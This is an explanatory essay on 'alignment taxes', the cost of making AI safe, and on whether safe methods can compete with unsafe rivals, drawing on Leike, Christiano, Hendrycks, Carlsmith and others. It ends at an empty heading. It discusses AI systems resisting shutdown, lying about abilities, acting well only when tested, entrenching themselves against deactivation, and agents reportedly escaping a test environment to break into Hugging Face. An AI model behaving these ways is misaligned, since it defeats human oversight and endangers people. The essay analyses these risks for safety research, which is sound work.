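# Whether AI alignment methods must compete with unsafe alternatives

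## What an alignment tax is and what it means to compete

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, defines it more narrowly, calling a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, whether or not it has the skill to succeed.

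The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems by trial and error instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They choose a score, and a training process adjusts the system until the score is high. Rohin Shah, in *What's been happening in AI alignment*, describes two ways for this to go wrong. The score can be a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted, which is a failure of outer alignment. Or the system can score well by following an aim that matches the intended one in training but not in new situations, which is a failure of inner alignment. In his toy example, a program that has learned tic-tac-toe is moved to Connect Four, where it keeps looking for three in a row instead of four and loses badly. The stakes are higher for systems able to automate scientific research, and Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* argues that trial-and-error training carries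 a substantial risk of giving such systems aims that nobody intended.

Preventing this usually has a cost, which researchers call an alignment tax, or sometimes a safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The relevant alternative is the cheapest unaligned system that does the same work, since a rival in a hurry would build that. Much of the tax consists of developers' time, computing power and worse results rather than money.

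Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." He posted the talk's main slide as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and Shah pointed out in a comment that the tax on the slide applies only to alignment and not to competence. This restriction makes sense because every developer wants a system that works, so the cost of making it work puts nobody at a disadvantage. The tax covers only the cost of work that a developer indifferent to alignment would skip.

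If there is no alignment tax, aligning a system loses nothing, and even a developer with no interest in safety has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning the system destroys all of its performance. Alignment is then impossible in practice, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. markovial and Dakara expect the truth to lie somewhere between these extremes, and competition between aligned and unaligned systems is a serious question only there.

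### Three forms of the tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives the most useful breakdown. His examples date from the time of the first ChatGPT and involve models that have long been superseded, but his categories still apply.

A performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model performs worse on some capability than the pretrained model it was made from (one that has learned from a large body of text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant). Each capability is measured separately, so a model can have a performance tax on translation and none on writing code. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back into the training recovered most of the loss,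 though not all of it.

A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model: researchers' time, computing power, software, and wages for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike makes what he calls a pretty rough guess that InstructGPT cost about 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this expense does not depend on the model's size. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort, so the tax shrinks as a share of the budget when models get bigger. But he adds that a company with more money in a model has reason to put a larger team on aligning it, so the share may not shrink that much in practice.

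A time tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. In Leike's account, the team first collected prompts and human-written answers and trained the model on them. It then collected human comparisons between answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions to train the first model further. Finally, people evaluated the result. Each step needed some repetition and debugging, and the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse much of the data and code. He warns against assuming that the same saving will apply to later models. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, the old procedure will no longer be adequate, and developers will need new methods, which also take time to build.

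### Lost performance as extra computing

A buyer can learn very little about the size of the alignment tax from a three-point drop on a translation test. Leike proposes converting the drop into the extra computing power the aligned model would need, at the time of use, to raise its score from Z′ to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

The simplest way to buy back quality is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match the unaligned model's one, computing per task doubles and the tax is 100%. Now suppose it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks. Out of ten tasks, nine cost one unit of computing each and one costs four, so the total is 13 units where the unaligned model would have used 10. The tax is 30% (Leike's post prints 40%, which counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model must produce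 one as well). In general, if a fraction p of tasks needs n answers and the rest need one:

tax = p × (n − 1)

This measure is convenient because computing has a price, so the tax can be added directly to a bill. But the 30% is an average, and a customer whose work consists entirely of the hard tenth pays a tax of 300%. The formula also leaves out the cost of having a person or a program pick the best of the four answers.

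More seriously, extra computing cannot make up for every loss. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and Leike counts this as a performance tax. If a restriction rules out a legitimate request altogether, running the model again will not help. The tax on that capability is then close to the maximum, even if the average tax is small.

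The choice of baseline matters at least as much. A raw pretrained model is awkward to use because it wasn't trained to be helpful, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size. Alignment therefore often improved the product, making the performance tax negative relative to the raw model. But a competitor could train its model to be helpful and skip any restrictions and safety checks its customers would not miss. Leike notes that the customers' preference for InstructGPT does not reflect the tax such restrictions impose. That tax is the relevant one for judging whether a developer that skips them would outcompete one that doesn't.

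### What it means to compete

A tax is a quantity. Whether a method is competitive depends also on the rivals, and on what they are competing for.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. In this report, a lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. A proposal has performance competitiveness if the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Leike's development and time taxes bear on training competitiveness, and his performance tax bears on performance competitiveness.

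Imitative amplification, one of the eleven proposals, shows how training competitiveness and performance competitiveness can differ. Developers train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, then repeat the process so that the help keeps improving. In the version with oversight, a person assisted by the previous model inspects each new one for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. Training competitiveness depends partly on this inspection. If the models are so opaque that they hardly ever pass, the team loses its lead through failed attempts. Performance competitiveness depends on whether people can break hard problems down into easier ones. If important work requires flashes of insight that no such breakdown reproduces, the system may well be safe but unable to do what its customers wanted.

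Hubinger insists on competitiveness because a worthwhile method has to improve on doing nothing. Doing nothing is safe in that it cannot itself cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world as dangerous as it was. His standard assumes that the team starts with "a reasonable lead", so a method can meet it and still be impractical for a company that is level with its rivals.

Daniel Kokotajlo had drawn similar distinctions two months earlier in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). He separates performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how cheaply developers can build and run it) and date (how soon it can exist). These match Leike's three taxes fairly well, except that Kokotajlo's cost includes running the system. His main addition is that the kind of contest determines which of the three matters, and he illustrates this with three contests, without claiming that any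 of them is likely.

In the first of three scenarios, a single AI system passes a threshold after which it improves very fast, giving its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Whoever gets there first controls the future, so a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if that system is twice as capable and half the price. In the second, AI systems take over more and more of the world economy across several decades, and no single party dominates. The most popular designs win on price and quality, and it hardly matters when they are finished. In the third, powerful factions struggle for almost ten years. The best strategic advice decides the outcome, and its price matters little.

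Whether a developer can bear an alignment tax therefore depends on the kind of competition it faces as well as the size of the tax. A nine-month delay would be fatal in the first of Kokotajlo's contests and barely noticeable in the second. A 30% tax on computing would be nearly irrelevant in the struggle between factions, but a serious handicap in an economy where buyers choose on price.

Kokotajlo devised these distinctions to think through a general worry that, if aligned AI systems have to compete with unaligned ones, at least one unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting corners that the aligned ones will not. The worry grows as competition on cost and performance intensifies. He also replies that this advantage may be small, in which case the unaligned system would win only if competition were extremely intense.

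### Paying the tax or reducing it

According to Shah's 2020 summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Christiano's talk divides the possible responses to the alignment tax into helping developers pay it and reducing it.

Helping to pay the tax means persuading companies and governments that alignment is worth the expense, or setting up agreements that make it easier for them to bear the expense together. Shah gives the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, as an example of such an agreement. Technical researchers can reduce the tax in two ways. They can make algorithms that are already easy to align more capable, so that developers sacrifice less by using them, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use.

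Christiano works on the second route. If researchers find a general method for turning a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning (in which a neural network learns from rewards), into alignable versions, every later improvement to the originals will carry over to the aligned versions automatically. Without such a method, alignment researchers may have to catch up after each advance, and the tax they had reduced would rise again.

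A developer will deploy the aligned system if the alignment tax is no larger than the tax it is willing to bear. Research lowers the tax, while persuasion and agreements raise the amount developers will bear. Competition lowers that amount, and Leike suspects that even a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive in a competitive market. An agreement among rivals can therefore work where persuading one of them would not, because a company that accepts a 10% tax doesn't fall behind if its rivals all accept the same tax.

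### The dispute

Everyone in this debate wants a low alignment tax, but they disagree about how low it must be for a method to count as a solution, and how much of the remaining tax institutions can offset. Their answers depend on how large the tax is, whether rivals will accept it too, and whether it applies once or again with every generation of models.

The strictest position is that an alignment method must be fully competitive, meaning that it keeps pace with even the most reckless developer at every level of capability, because anything less will eventually lose. A weaker standard requires only that a method be adequately competitive, meaning that its disadvantages are small enough, given the rivals and rules that actually exist, that no loss of control results. Joe Carlsmith's definition in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* allows for this weaker standard because it requires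 access to "some significant portion" of the benefits of superintelligent AI, not all of them.

Other writers propose changing the competition rather than making alignment methods competitive enough to win it. Some propose a pivotal act, in which a task-limited system (an AI built to do one bounded job and not to act freely in the world) helps its owners stop everyone else from building a catastrophic system. After that, its competitiveness hardly matters. Some rely on the front-runner having a large enough lead that it could give up part of it for safety and still be ahead. Advocates of regulation and industry agreements want every frontier developer, meaning any company or state project building the most capable systems of its day, to bear the same tax, so that none loses its position by doing so. Advocates of an international agreement argue that it must bind states too, because a national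 rule leaves foreign rivals free to avoid the tax.

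## The case that an uncompetitive method is not a solution

In 2017 Christiano set out the strict position, that researchers should find ways to build aligned systems as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. A method meets this standard only if it needs little extra data, computing power or specialised engineering, and leaves developers free to use whatever techniques work best. He would also accept overhead that shrinks towards zero, as a share of the total, as systems become more powerful. He remarked that avoiding an unsafe AI system is easy, because one can build a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much one has to give up.

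He gave two reasons for holding alignment research to this standard, and a person can accept either without the other. The first is about how researchers should judge their own proposals, and the second is about how developers will behave.

### Guarding against optimism

Suppose an alignment method works only if developers avoid a certain training technique. The method clearly isn't competitive in general, since someone else can use the technique. But the size of the disadvantage is very hard to estimate, because it depends on how useful the technique turns out to be in systems that nobody has built yet.

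In 2020, for example, Hubinger treated it as an open question whether powerful AI would require reinforcement learning or whether training a model to imitate human language would be enough. A method that ruled out reinforcement learning would have been almost fully competitive if imitation was enough, but hardly competitive at all if it wasn't.

Christiano worries about how researchers handle this kind of uncertainty. Someone who likes a method can guess, far too optimistically, that its overhead will probably be tolerable, without making a claim precise enough to check. Asking whether a method plausibly has no overhead leaves less room for wishful thinking. For a similar reason, Christiano prefers methods that work with many different techniques. A method that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in unforeseen ones.

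This argument is about which research to pursue. It shows that an early estimate of a 10% tax deserves little trust, but not that a tax of that size would be fatal. The argument is somewhat weaker once developers have built systems with and without a method and measured the difference, although the result may not hold for the next generation of models.

Such a strict standard could lead researchers to neglect a method that has a modest competitive disadvantage but would have been good enough. Christiano plans to aim for requirements that would certainly be enough, and to weaken them only if researchers find a fundamental obstacle. He thinks even finding an obstacle would be useful, because people who knew exactly why alignment was impossible without a large competitive disadvantage could build the institutions needed to cope. But researchers may spend years looking for a method with no disadvantage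 and neither find one nor prove that none exists. The difficulty of estimating a method's disadvantage is a good reason to distrust a method that has one, but a rather weak reason to abandon it.

### Why nobody can use a costly method alone

Christiano's other argument would hold even if everyone knew the exact size of the tax. Suppose it is 20%, and a company that accepts it gets a system it can reliably control. Some rivals will decide that avoiding the tax is worth the risk. By default, the most efficient systems will belong to whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps to people who want AI that humans do not control. The careful company's own system is safer, but others can still build dangerous ones and may take its business.

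A government could require every company in its country to pay the tax. Christiano thinks that enforcing such a rule would be a huge headache, and that the international problem is worse. A less prudent country could overtake one that held back its own AI industry, so the more cautious country would need an agreement with its competitors. The same difficulty arises if developers decide that superhuman systems are too dangerous to build, because their restraint would last only as long as everyone else with access to the technology held back too.

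Developers might all prefer that everyone use a safe but uncompetitive method rather than nobody, but each still gains by being the only one who doesn't use it. Christiano therefore concludes that nobody can use an uncompetitive method unilaterally, and that relying on one requires global coordination.

### Why a harmless system is not enough

A developer could try to avoid the problem by building a system too weak or too restricted to do damage. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that anyone who only wants a harmless object could use a sponge, but that a sponge would not stop another laboratory from building a system that destroys the world six months later.

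This reply depends on how quickly others catch up. Yudkowsky observes that the processors used to train AI are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it. If all the powerful developers refrained from building such AI, weaker ones would build it later. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline.

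Hubinger, who rejects doing nothing for much the same reason, lists ways a safe system could reduce the risk from everyone else's systems. It could serve as a model for building safe advanced AI, be powerful enough to help with further alignment research, or give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else that they could use to reduce the risk in other ways.

Only the decisive advantage requires the system to outperform its rivals. A system that costs three times as much to run as an unsafe competitor would do badly on the open market but might still produce useful alignment research. Yudkowsky's requirement is also about power, not price, since he wants a system capable of a pivotal act. The sponge argument therefore sets a minimum for what a safe system must be able to do, but it doesn't show that the system must be as cheap as every unsafe alternative.

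### From competition to disaster

These points belong to a more general argument that safe systems will lose to unsafe ones. It can be written as a series of steps:

1. A safe AI system costs more, or does less, than the cheapest unsafe system.
2. Several companies or states can build the technology.
3. Buyers and governments reward capability and low cost, and pay little extra for safety.
4. At least one developer skips the cost of safety.
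5. Either influence passes to whoever has the most capable systems, or a single unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster.
6. Humans therefore lose control of AI, even though someone knows how to build it safely.

Sensible people may forgo safety even when the result could be a catastrophe. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an example from war. In it, military leaders estimate that giving their AI systems more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. If they refuse while the enemy goes ahead, they are certain to lose the war. Assuming that autonomy would otherwise prevent defeat, they do better by taking the risk unless they consider losing control more than ten times as bad as losing the war. Hendrycks points out that people at war often regard defeat as the end of everything they care about, so many leaders would take the risk. The rest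 of the world would share it without having any say.

The two possibilities in the fifth step lead to very different endings, and they do not depend on the same assumptions.

In a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described how humans could gradually lose influence. He imagines a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human being. Even without a war or an uprising, people understand less and less of what is going on. Christiano compares them to a very rich man who gives his subordinates instructions that are never carried out, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

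He sees two obstacles to reversing this. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who stop delegating work to it have no comparable alternative, and opting out becomes a very hard coordination problem. People may also be unsure whether things are going well, and by the time they are sure, the systems may be powerful enough to stop them from changing course.

For competition to produce this ending, buyers must keep choosing systems by price and performance, and their choices must shift real influence to the careless developers. No single system has to be capable of causing a disaster, but the careless developers must keep their advantage for a long time. If customers abandon unsafe systems after a few expensive failures, the drift may stop or reverse. The size of the tax matters a great deal, because a developer with slightly higher costs loses ground much more slowly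 than one whose costs are double.

A single developer could cause a catastrophe regardless of what buyers want, because an AI system can do enormous harm without attracting a customer. Careful developers might own 99% of the world's AI and still be unable to prevent it. This argument holds only if at least one developer doesn't use the safer but less competitive method, the resulting system is powerful enough to cause a disaster, and nobody can stop it in time.

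A simple calculation shows how the danger grows with the number of developers. If there are n of them, and each has an independent probability p of skipping the cost of safety, the probability that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers are each 90% likely to be careful, the probability P that at least one builds an unsafe system is about 65%. With thirty developers, it is about 96%. This calculation assumes that developers act independently, but a new law or a frightening accident would influence all of them at once. P is also higher than the probability of disaster if other people have some chance of containing the unsafe system. Still, the calculation shows why good behaviour by most developers offers little protection when a single failure is enough to cause disaster.

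The tax affects this calculation only by raising p, because a higher tax gives each developer more reason to skip it. Once one developer has built a dangerous system, it makes no difference whether that developer saved 1% or 50%.

### The evolutionary version

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, describes the gradual ending as evolution by natural selection. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, he argues that natural selection operates on any population whose members differ (variation), whose later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and in which some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions do not require genes. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones or imitate those of their competitors, and the more useful systems spread.

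He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He also argues that natural selection may become the dominant influence on AI development, because competition weakens the measures humans would otherwise use to shape their systems.

In one of his examples, some companies give their AI agents the rule "don't break the law", while less responsible ones use "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents with the looser rule have more options, which they may rarely use, but they do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. In another example, one AI system is easy to deactivate, and another is so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be painful. The company is more likely to deactivate the first system, so being easy to switch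 off makes a system safer but also less likely to survive.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies resemble their originals exactly, it reduces to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if systems with more of the trait leave fewer copies. Suppose half of all AI agents have the strict rule about the law and half have the loose one. If each strict agent leaves one copy and each loose agent leaves 1.2, the strict share falls from 50% to about 45% in one generation, even if nobody wants or notices the change.

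The evolutionary version of the selection argument requires only small differences between systems and customers who pick the product that works best, whereas the numbered version requires some developer to decide to skip safety measures. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers succeed in building altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program based on deep learning, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but people could no longer read off the reasons for its moves. He argues that developers gave up transparency step by step because they were competing to build the most impressive models.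 *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, extends the idea to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, and classes this behaviour as selfish because it reduces human control.

This history supports a narrower claim than the one he needs. Developers gave up transparency for an enormous gain in performance, at a time when an opaque chess program endangered nobody. We can infer little from that about whether they would give up a safeguard against catastrophe to save 10%.

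### Who does the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks relies on verbal arguments where an actual model would be very useful, and that biology and economics have plenty of them. The Price equation does not answer this complaint, because it gives the consequences of a set of copying rates, and the disagreement is about what those rates will be.

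Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that the rates depend on who controls reproduction. Wild animals evolve selfish traits because nothing selects them except survival. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but humans decide which dogs breed, and in many breeds they have selected for obedience and low aggression. An aggressive dog often leaves no offspring because its owners put it down. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in this sense. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with variations.

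In the example of the two legal rules, customers and regulators who disliked the looser agents could reduce those agents' copies from 1.2 to 0.8. The same evolutionary process would then favour the safer, strict agents, whose share would rise from 50% to about 56%.

Boudry and Friederich add that other dangerous technologies have become safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, although some early critics predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards.

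These cases have limits, some of which Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Nuclear engineers can concentrate on a few well-understood kinds of failure, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in many ways, and its designers don't fully understand how it works. Safety also has to benefit the people who choose. An airline passenger doesn't want to die in a crash, but a company that buys a cheap and slightly dangerous AI system may keep all the savings while everyone else bears most of the risk. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as consumers' preferences. Their examples therefore show that competition can improve safety when the right rules are in place, whereas Hendrycks fears competition without those rules.

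Deception is a harder problem for their view, because people can select only for what they can observe. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by running differently during them, and Hendrycks expects that an AI agent could learn to behave well whenever it detects a test. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain how selection produced those aims. This is a fair answer to the evolutionary argument, but they acknowledge that it doesn't address the risk from a system that acquired bad aims some other way, such as through flawed training.

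They also agree with Hendrycks that if humans lost control of how AI systems reproduce, selection could favour dominance and self-preservation, as it does in nature. Systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Even a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI for lethality, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

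In April 2026 a group of researchers published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute whose researchers took part, says the group warns that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge and will create special risks. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that humans have kept today's systems completely domesticated for as long as they have existed, but he supports the group's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. One reader objected that agents running on OpenAI's models had recently escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents had not gone feral by Boudry and Friederich's definition, because people still decided which models to train and release. But the incident does show that a developer can control the reproduction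 of its systems and still lose control of what they do.

### How far the argument reaches

In his coordination argument, Christiano explains why a developer is unlikely to adopt a less efficient method alone. The method could still be part of a solution unless coordination fails, and Christiano doesn't claim that it will. He expects that society will ultimately be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment. But he argues that a greater loss makes coordination harder, and that researchers should make it as easy as they can.

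On this view, a method becomes gradually less useful as the tax it imposes on developers rises. More developers would sign an agreement to accept a 5% tax than a 50% tax, and fewer of them would cheat. Even a method with a 50% tax would be worth having, because it would make it possible for developers to obey a law requiring them to align their systems. Such a law is useless if nobody knows how to do that.

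Hendrycks also concedes that global coordination could prevent the competition that natural selection depends on, although he says the degree of coordination needed would be unprecedented. He ends by urging companies and countries to try to coordinate. This advice makes sense only if people can change the conditions that reward unsafe systems.

A free method would not be sufficient either. It would help most to prevent the gradual ending, because customers would have no reason to move to careless developers if careful ones no longer had higher costs or worse products. It would help less to prevent a disaster caused by a single developer, who may skip a safeguard for reasons other than cost. The developer may be in too much of a hurry to apply the method properly, or may not believe that the danger exists. Hendrycks quotes prominent AI scientists who regard the eventual replacement of humans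 by machines as natural or even welcome, and someone with that view would have no reason to align a system with human wishes, even if doing so were free.

Some dangers would remain even if everyone used the method. An aligned system controlled by terrorists would try to help them. Well-meaning owners can also produce a bad result together. Hendrycks gives the example of a fishery, where each fisher gains by catching as many fish as possible even though none wants the stock to collapse. AI systems that faithfully served competing owners could exhaust a shared resource in the same way, but faster.

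Suppose a competitive alignment method reduced each developer's probability of skipping alignment from 10% to 1%. With ten developers, the chance that at least one builds an unsafe system would fall from about 65% to about 10%. If the remaining 1% comes from people who are reckless or hostile, making alignment even more competitive will not change their minds, and reducing the risk further will require limiting who can build such systems or being able to stop them.

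## The case for a weaker standard: competitive enough for the situation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about alignment in a personal capacity, asks less of a method than Christiano does. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets two goals. The first is to avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems go rogue on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. A system goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. The second goal is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task.

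The word "main" leaves room for an alignment tax. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, an earlier version of the essay, Carlsmith allows that safe systems might run 10% slower or arrive after some delay. A method that made a system a thousand times slower in use would have a very serious drawback even without any rivals, because its owners would get so little out of it. He doesn't say at what point between these figures the tax becomes too large.

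Carlsmith also counts fewer outcomes as failures. If people willingly hand most decisions to AI systems that never go rogue, he doesn't call it a loss of control, although he accepts that the result could be bad. Competition could therefore push humans out of most decisions without anyone failing by his standard, which leaves out part of the gradual ending that worries Christiano.

### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

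Carlsmith distinguishes three ways not to fail. People avoid the alignment problem if they keep control and never build superintelligent agents, meaning systems that make and carry out their own long-term plans. This is the current situation. They handle the problem if they build such agents and keep control of them, but can't safely use most of the agents' abilities. For example, they might use the agents only for mathematics or only in a very restrictive environment. They solve the problem if they keep control and can also safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

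Solving the problem brings the benefits by definition, but people might also get them while only avoiding or handling it. They could run large numbers of fast AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than humans, or copy human minds onto computers. These routes might well be slower or more expensive, but for some purposes the loss could be small. If experiments on real patients and tissues are the slowest part of curing cancer, a superintelligent system might not finish much sooner than a slightly superhuman one.

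Carlsmith uses the term "costly non-failure" for an outcome in which people keep control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and he thinks people should accept this outcome if necessary. A method far too restrictive to attract customers could therefore still be worth using. But a world that avoids building superintelligent agents must either keep preventing everyone from building them or eventually learn to handle them, and the benefits it has given up will keep tempting people to build them.

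### Full and adequate competitiveness

Carlsmith introduced the distinction between full and adequate competitiveness. A fully competitive method would need an extremely low alignment tax at every stage, up to the most powerful systems possible. He thinks an adequately competitive method is enough, provided that the competition that actually exists doesn't lead to a loss of control.

One of his reasons is that nobody has to work out today how to align the most powerful AI possible. If people can get safe help from the first superintelligent systems, those systems can do most of the work of aligning their successors. If they report that they can't find a safe way to continue, humans working alone wouldn't have found one either.

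He also doubts that every reckless rival will stay reckless. Nearly everyone has reason to avoid losing control of their own AI, so careful developers may be able to get a rival to change its behaviour by sharing better information or techniques that make caution easier. Even a developer who cares only about building the most powerful system may not be able to avoid the alignment problem forever. If its systems acquire goals of their own, they may want their successors to share those goals, and would then have an alignment problem too. This would not help people who had already lost control, but it weakens the assumption that unsafe AI can keep improving without anyone putting effort into alignment.

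In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith gives a numerical example of why a rival might hold back. Countries A and B can each rush to build superintelligent AI. If A gets there first, the risk of extinction is 50%, and if humanity survives, A dominates the world. If B gets there first, the risk is 60%. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10% and neither dominates.

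Suppose the first country assigns a value of 1 to a world it dominates, v to a shared world, and 0 to extinction. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9v. Holding back is better whenever v is more than about 0.56, so the country would rush only if it valued dominance nearly twice as highly as sharing. If its rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too, assuming it would win. Each country therefore wants to match the other, and an agreement to hold back could last because neither would gain by breaking it.

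The example depends on both countries believing the percentages. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush no matter what its rival does, and won't want an agreement either. So how competitive a method needs to be depends partly on what rivals believe, and those beliefs can change.

Adequate competitiveness is hard to use as a guide to research because it depends on the outcome. A 20% tax is adequate only if no disaster follows, which a researcher choosing between two methods can't know. Christiano's worry about wishful thinking applies fully here. Carlsmith's standard is closer to what would prevent a disaster, but applying it in advance requires forecasting how rivals and governments will behave.

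### What the first safe systems are for

Carlsmith cares most about what he calls transition benefits, the ways safe AI could help with the arrival of still more advanced AI. The term covers designing safer successors, improving coordination between rivals, and dealing with the risks that incautious developers create, but not benefits such as curing cancer.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the range. Safety research extends the range and lowers the tax on building a given level of capability safely. A method with a high tax may therefore be needed only briefly, if the systems it produces can find a method with a lower tax.

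Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, gives examples of other kinds of help. AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in computer security, making it harder for a rogue system to escape or seize computing power. They could run tests for dangerous behaviour and improve forecasts, giving developers who doubt the risk better evidence. They could also help rivals negotiate agreements, and design ways to verify that each side keeps them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a pivotal act, because many small improvements by many people could add up to the same result.

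Carlsmith describes a contest between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, safe AI systems help improve safety, so people can safely use more capable systems and get more help from them. If only the first loop benefits from AI labour, human safety researchers will probably be too few and too slow to keep up. The second loop would work best while AI is capable enough to help a great deal but not yet capable of overpowering humanity. Carlsmith is unsure whether there will be such a period, or how long it would last.

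Some people think the second loop can't start this way. Carlsmith says the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, believe roughly that AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, which will require humans with enhanced abilities. If they are right, a safe but less competitive system can't reduce the tax for its successors, and the weaker standard loses much of its appeal.

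Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that people can begin with AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, rather than with a superintelligence. Building this AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he expects it to be much easier. Anyone who believes that humans could eventually align a superintelligence by themselves should therefore expect that they could build this AI too.

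### How the bearable tax depends on use

Leike had already argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the same tax can be ruinous in one use and unimportant in another. He suspects that even a 10% tax may be prohibitive in an open market, where customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers very easily. He mentions that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions than DALL·E 2, became more widely used than it did, but warns that the products also differed in other ways.

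An AI system that does alignment research inside a laboratory has no customers to lose. If it needs far more computing power than an unsafe system would, the developer can simply pay for it, provided the total amount of work is small enough. Let c be the cost of the work before the tax, as a share of the cost of developing the new model, and let t be the tax. The work then costs:

total = c × (1 + t)

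In Leike's example, c is 1% and the tax is 1,000%, so t is 10. The total is 1% × (1 + 10), or 11% of the model's development cost. A company can spread this expense over all its customers, whereas a 10% performance tax makes every request more expensive.

Leike concludes that a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable for this purpose. The higher figure needs a smaller c. If c is 1%, a tax of 100 times brings the total to 101%, so aligning the model costs slightly more than developing it. If c is 0.1%, the total is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the tax on each new model isn't much higher than on the last, since otherwise the taxes would compound.

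He considers a second possibility, in which researchers need to find only one solution that will work for all later systems. The tax then matters only if it raises the cost of finding that solution above what humanity could pay in time. If the search would cost $1 billion without a tax and $200 billion is available, even a tax of 100 times the original cost would be affordable. If the search would cost $50 billion without a tax, the highest affordable tax would be 300%.

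More money can buy more computing power, but it can't always make a sequence of experiments finish sooner. Leike warns that if alignment research falls behind, developers will have to slow down or pause, which would be very difficult to coordinate. It may therefore be fine to pay ten times as much for an automated alignment researcher, but its results could come too late to be useful if they took ten times as long.

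### Whether AI can provide the help

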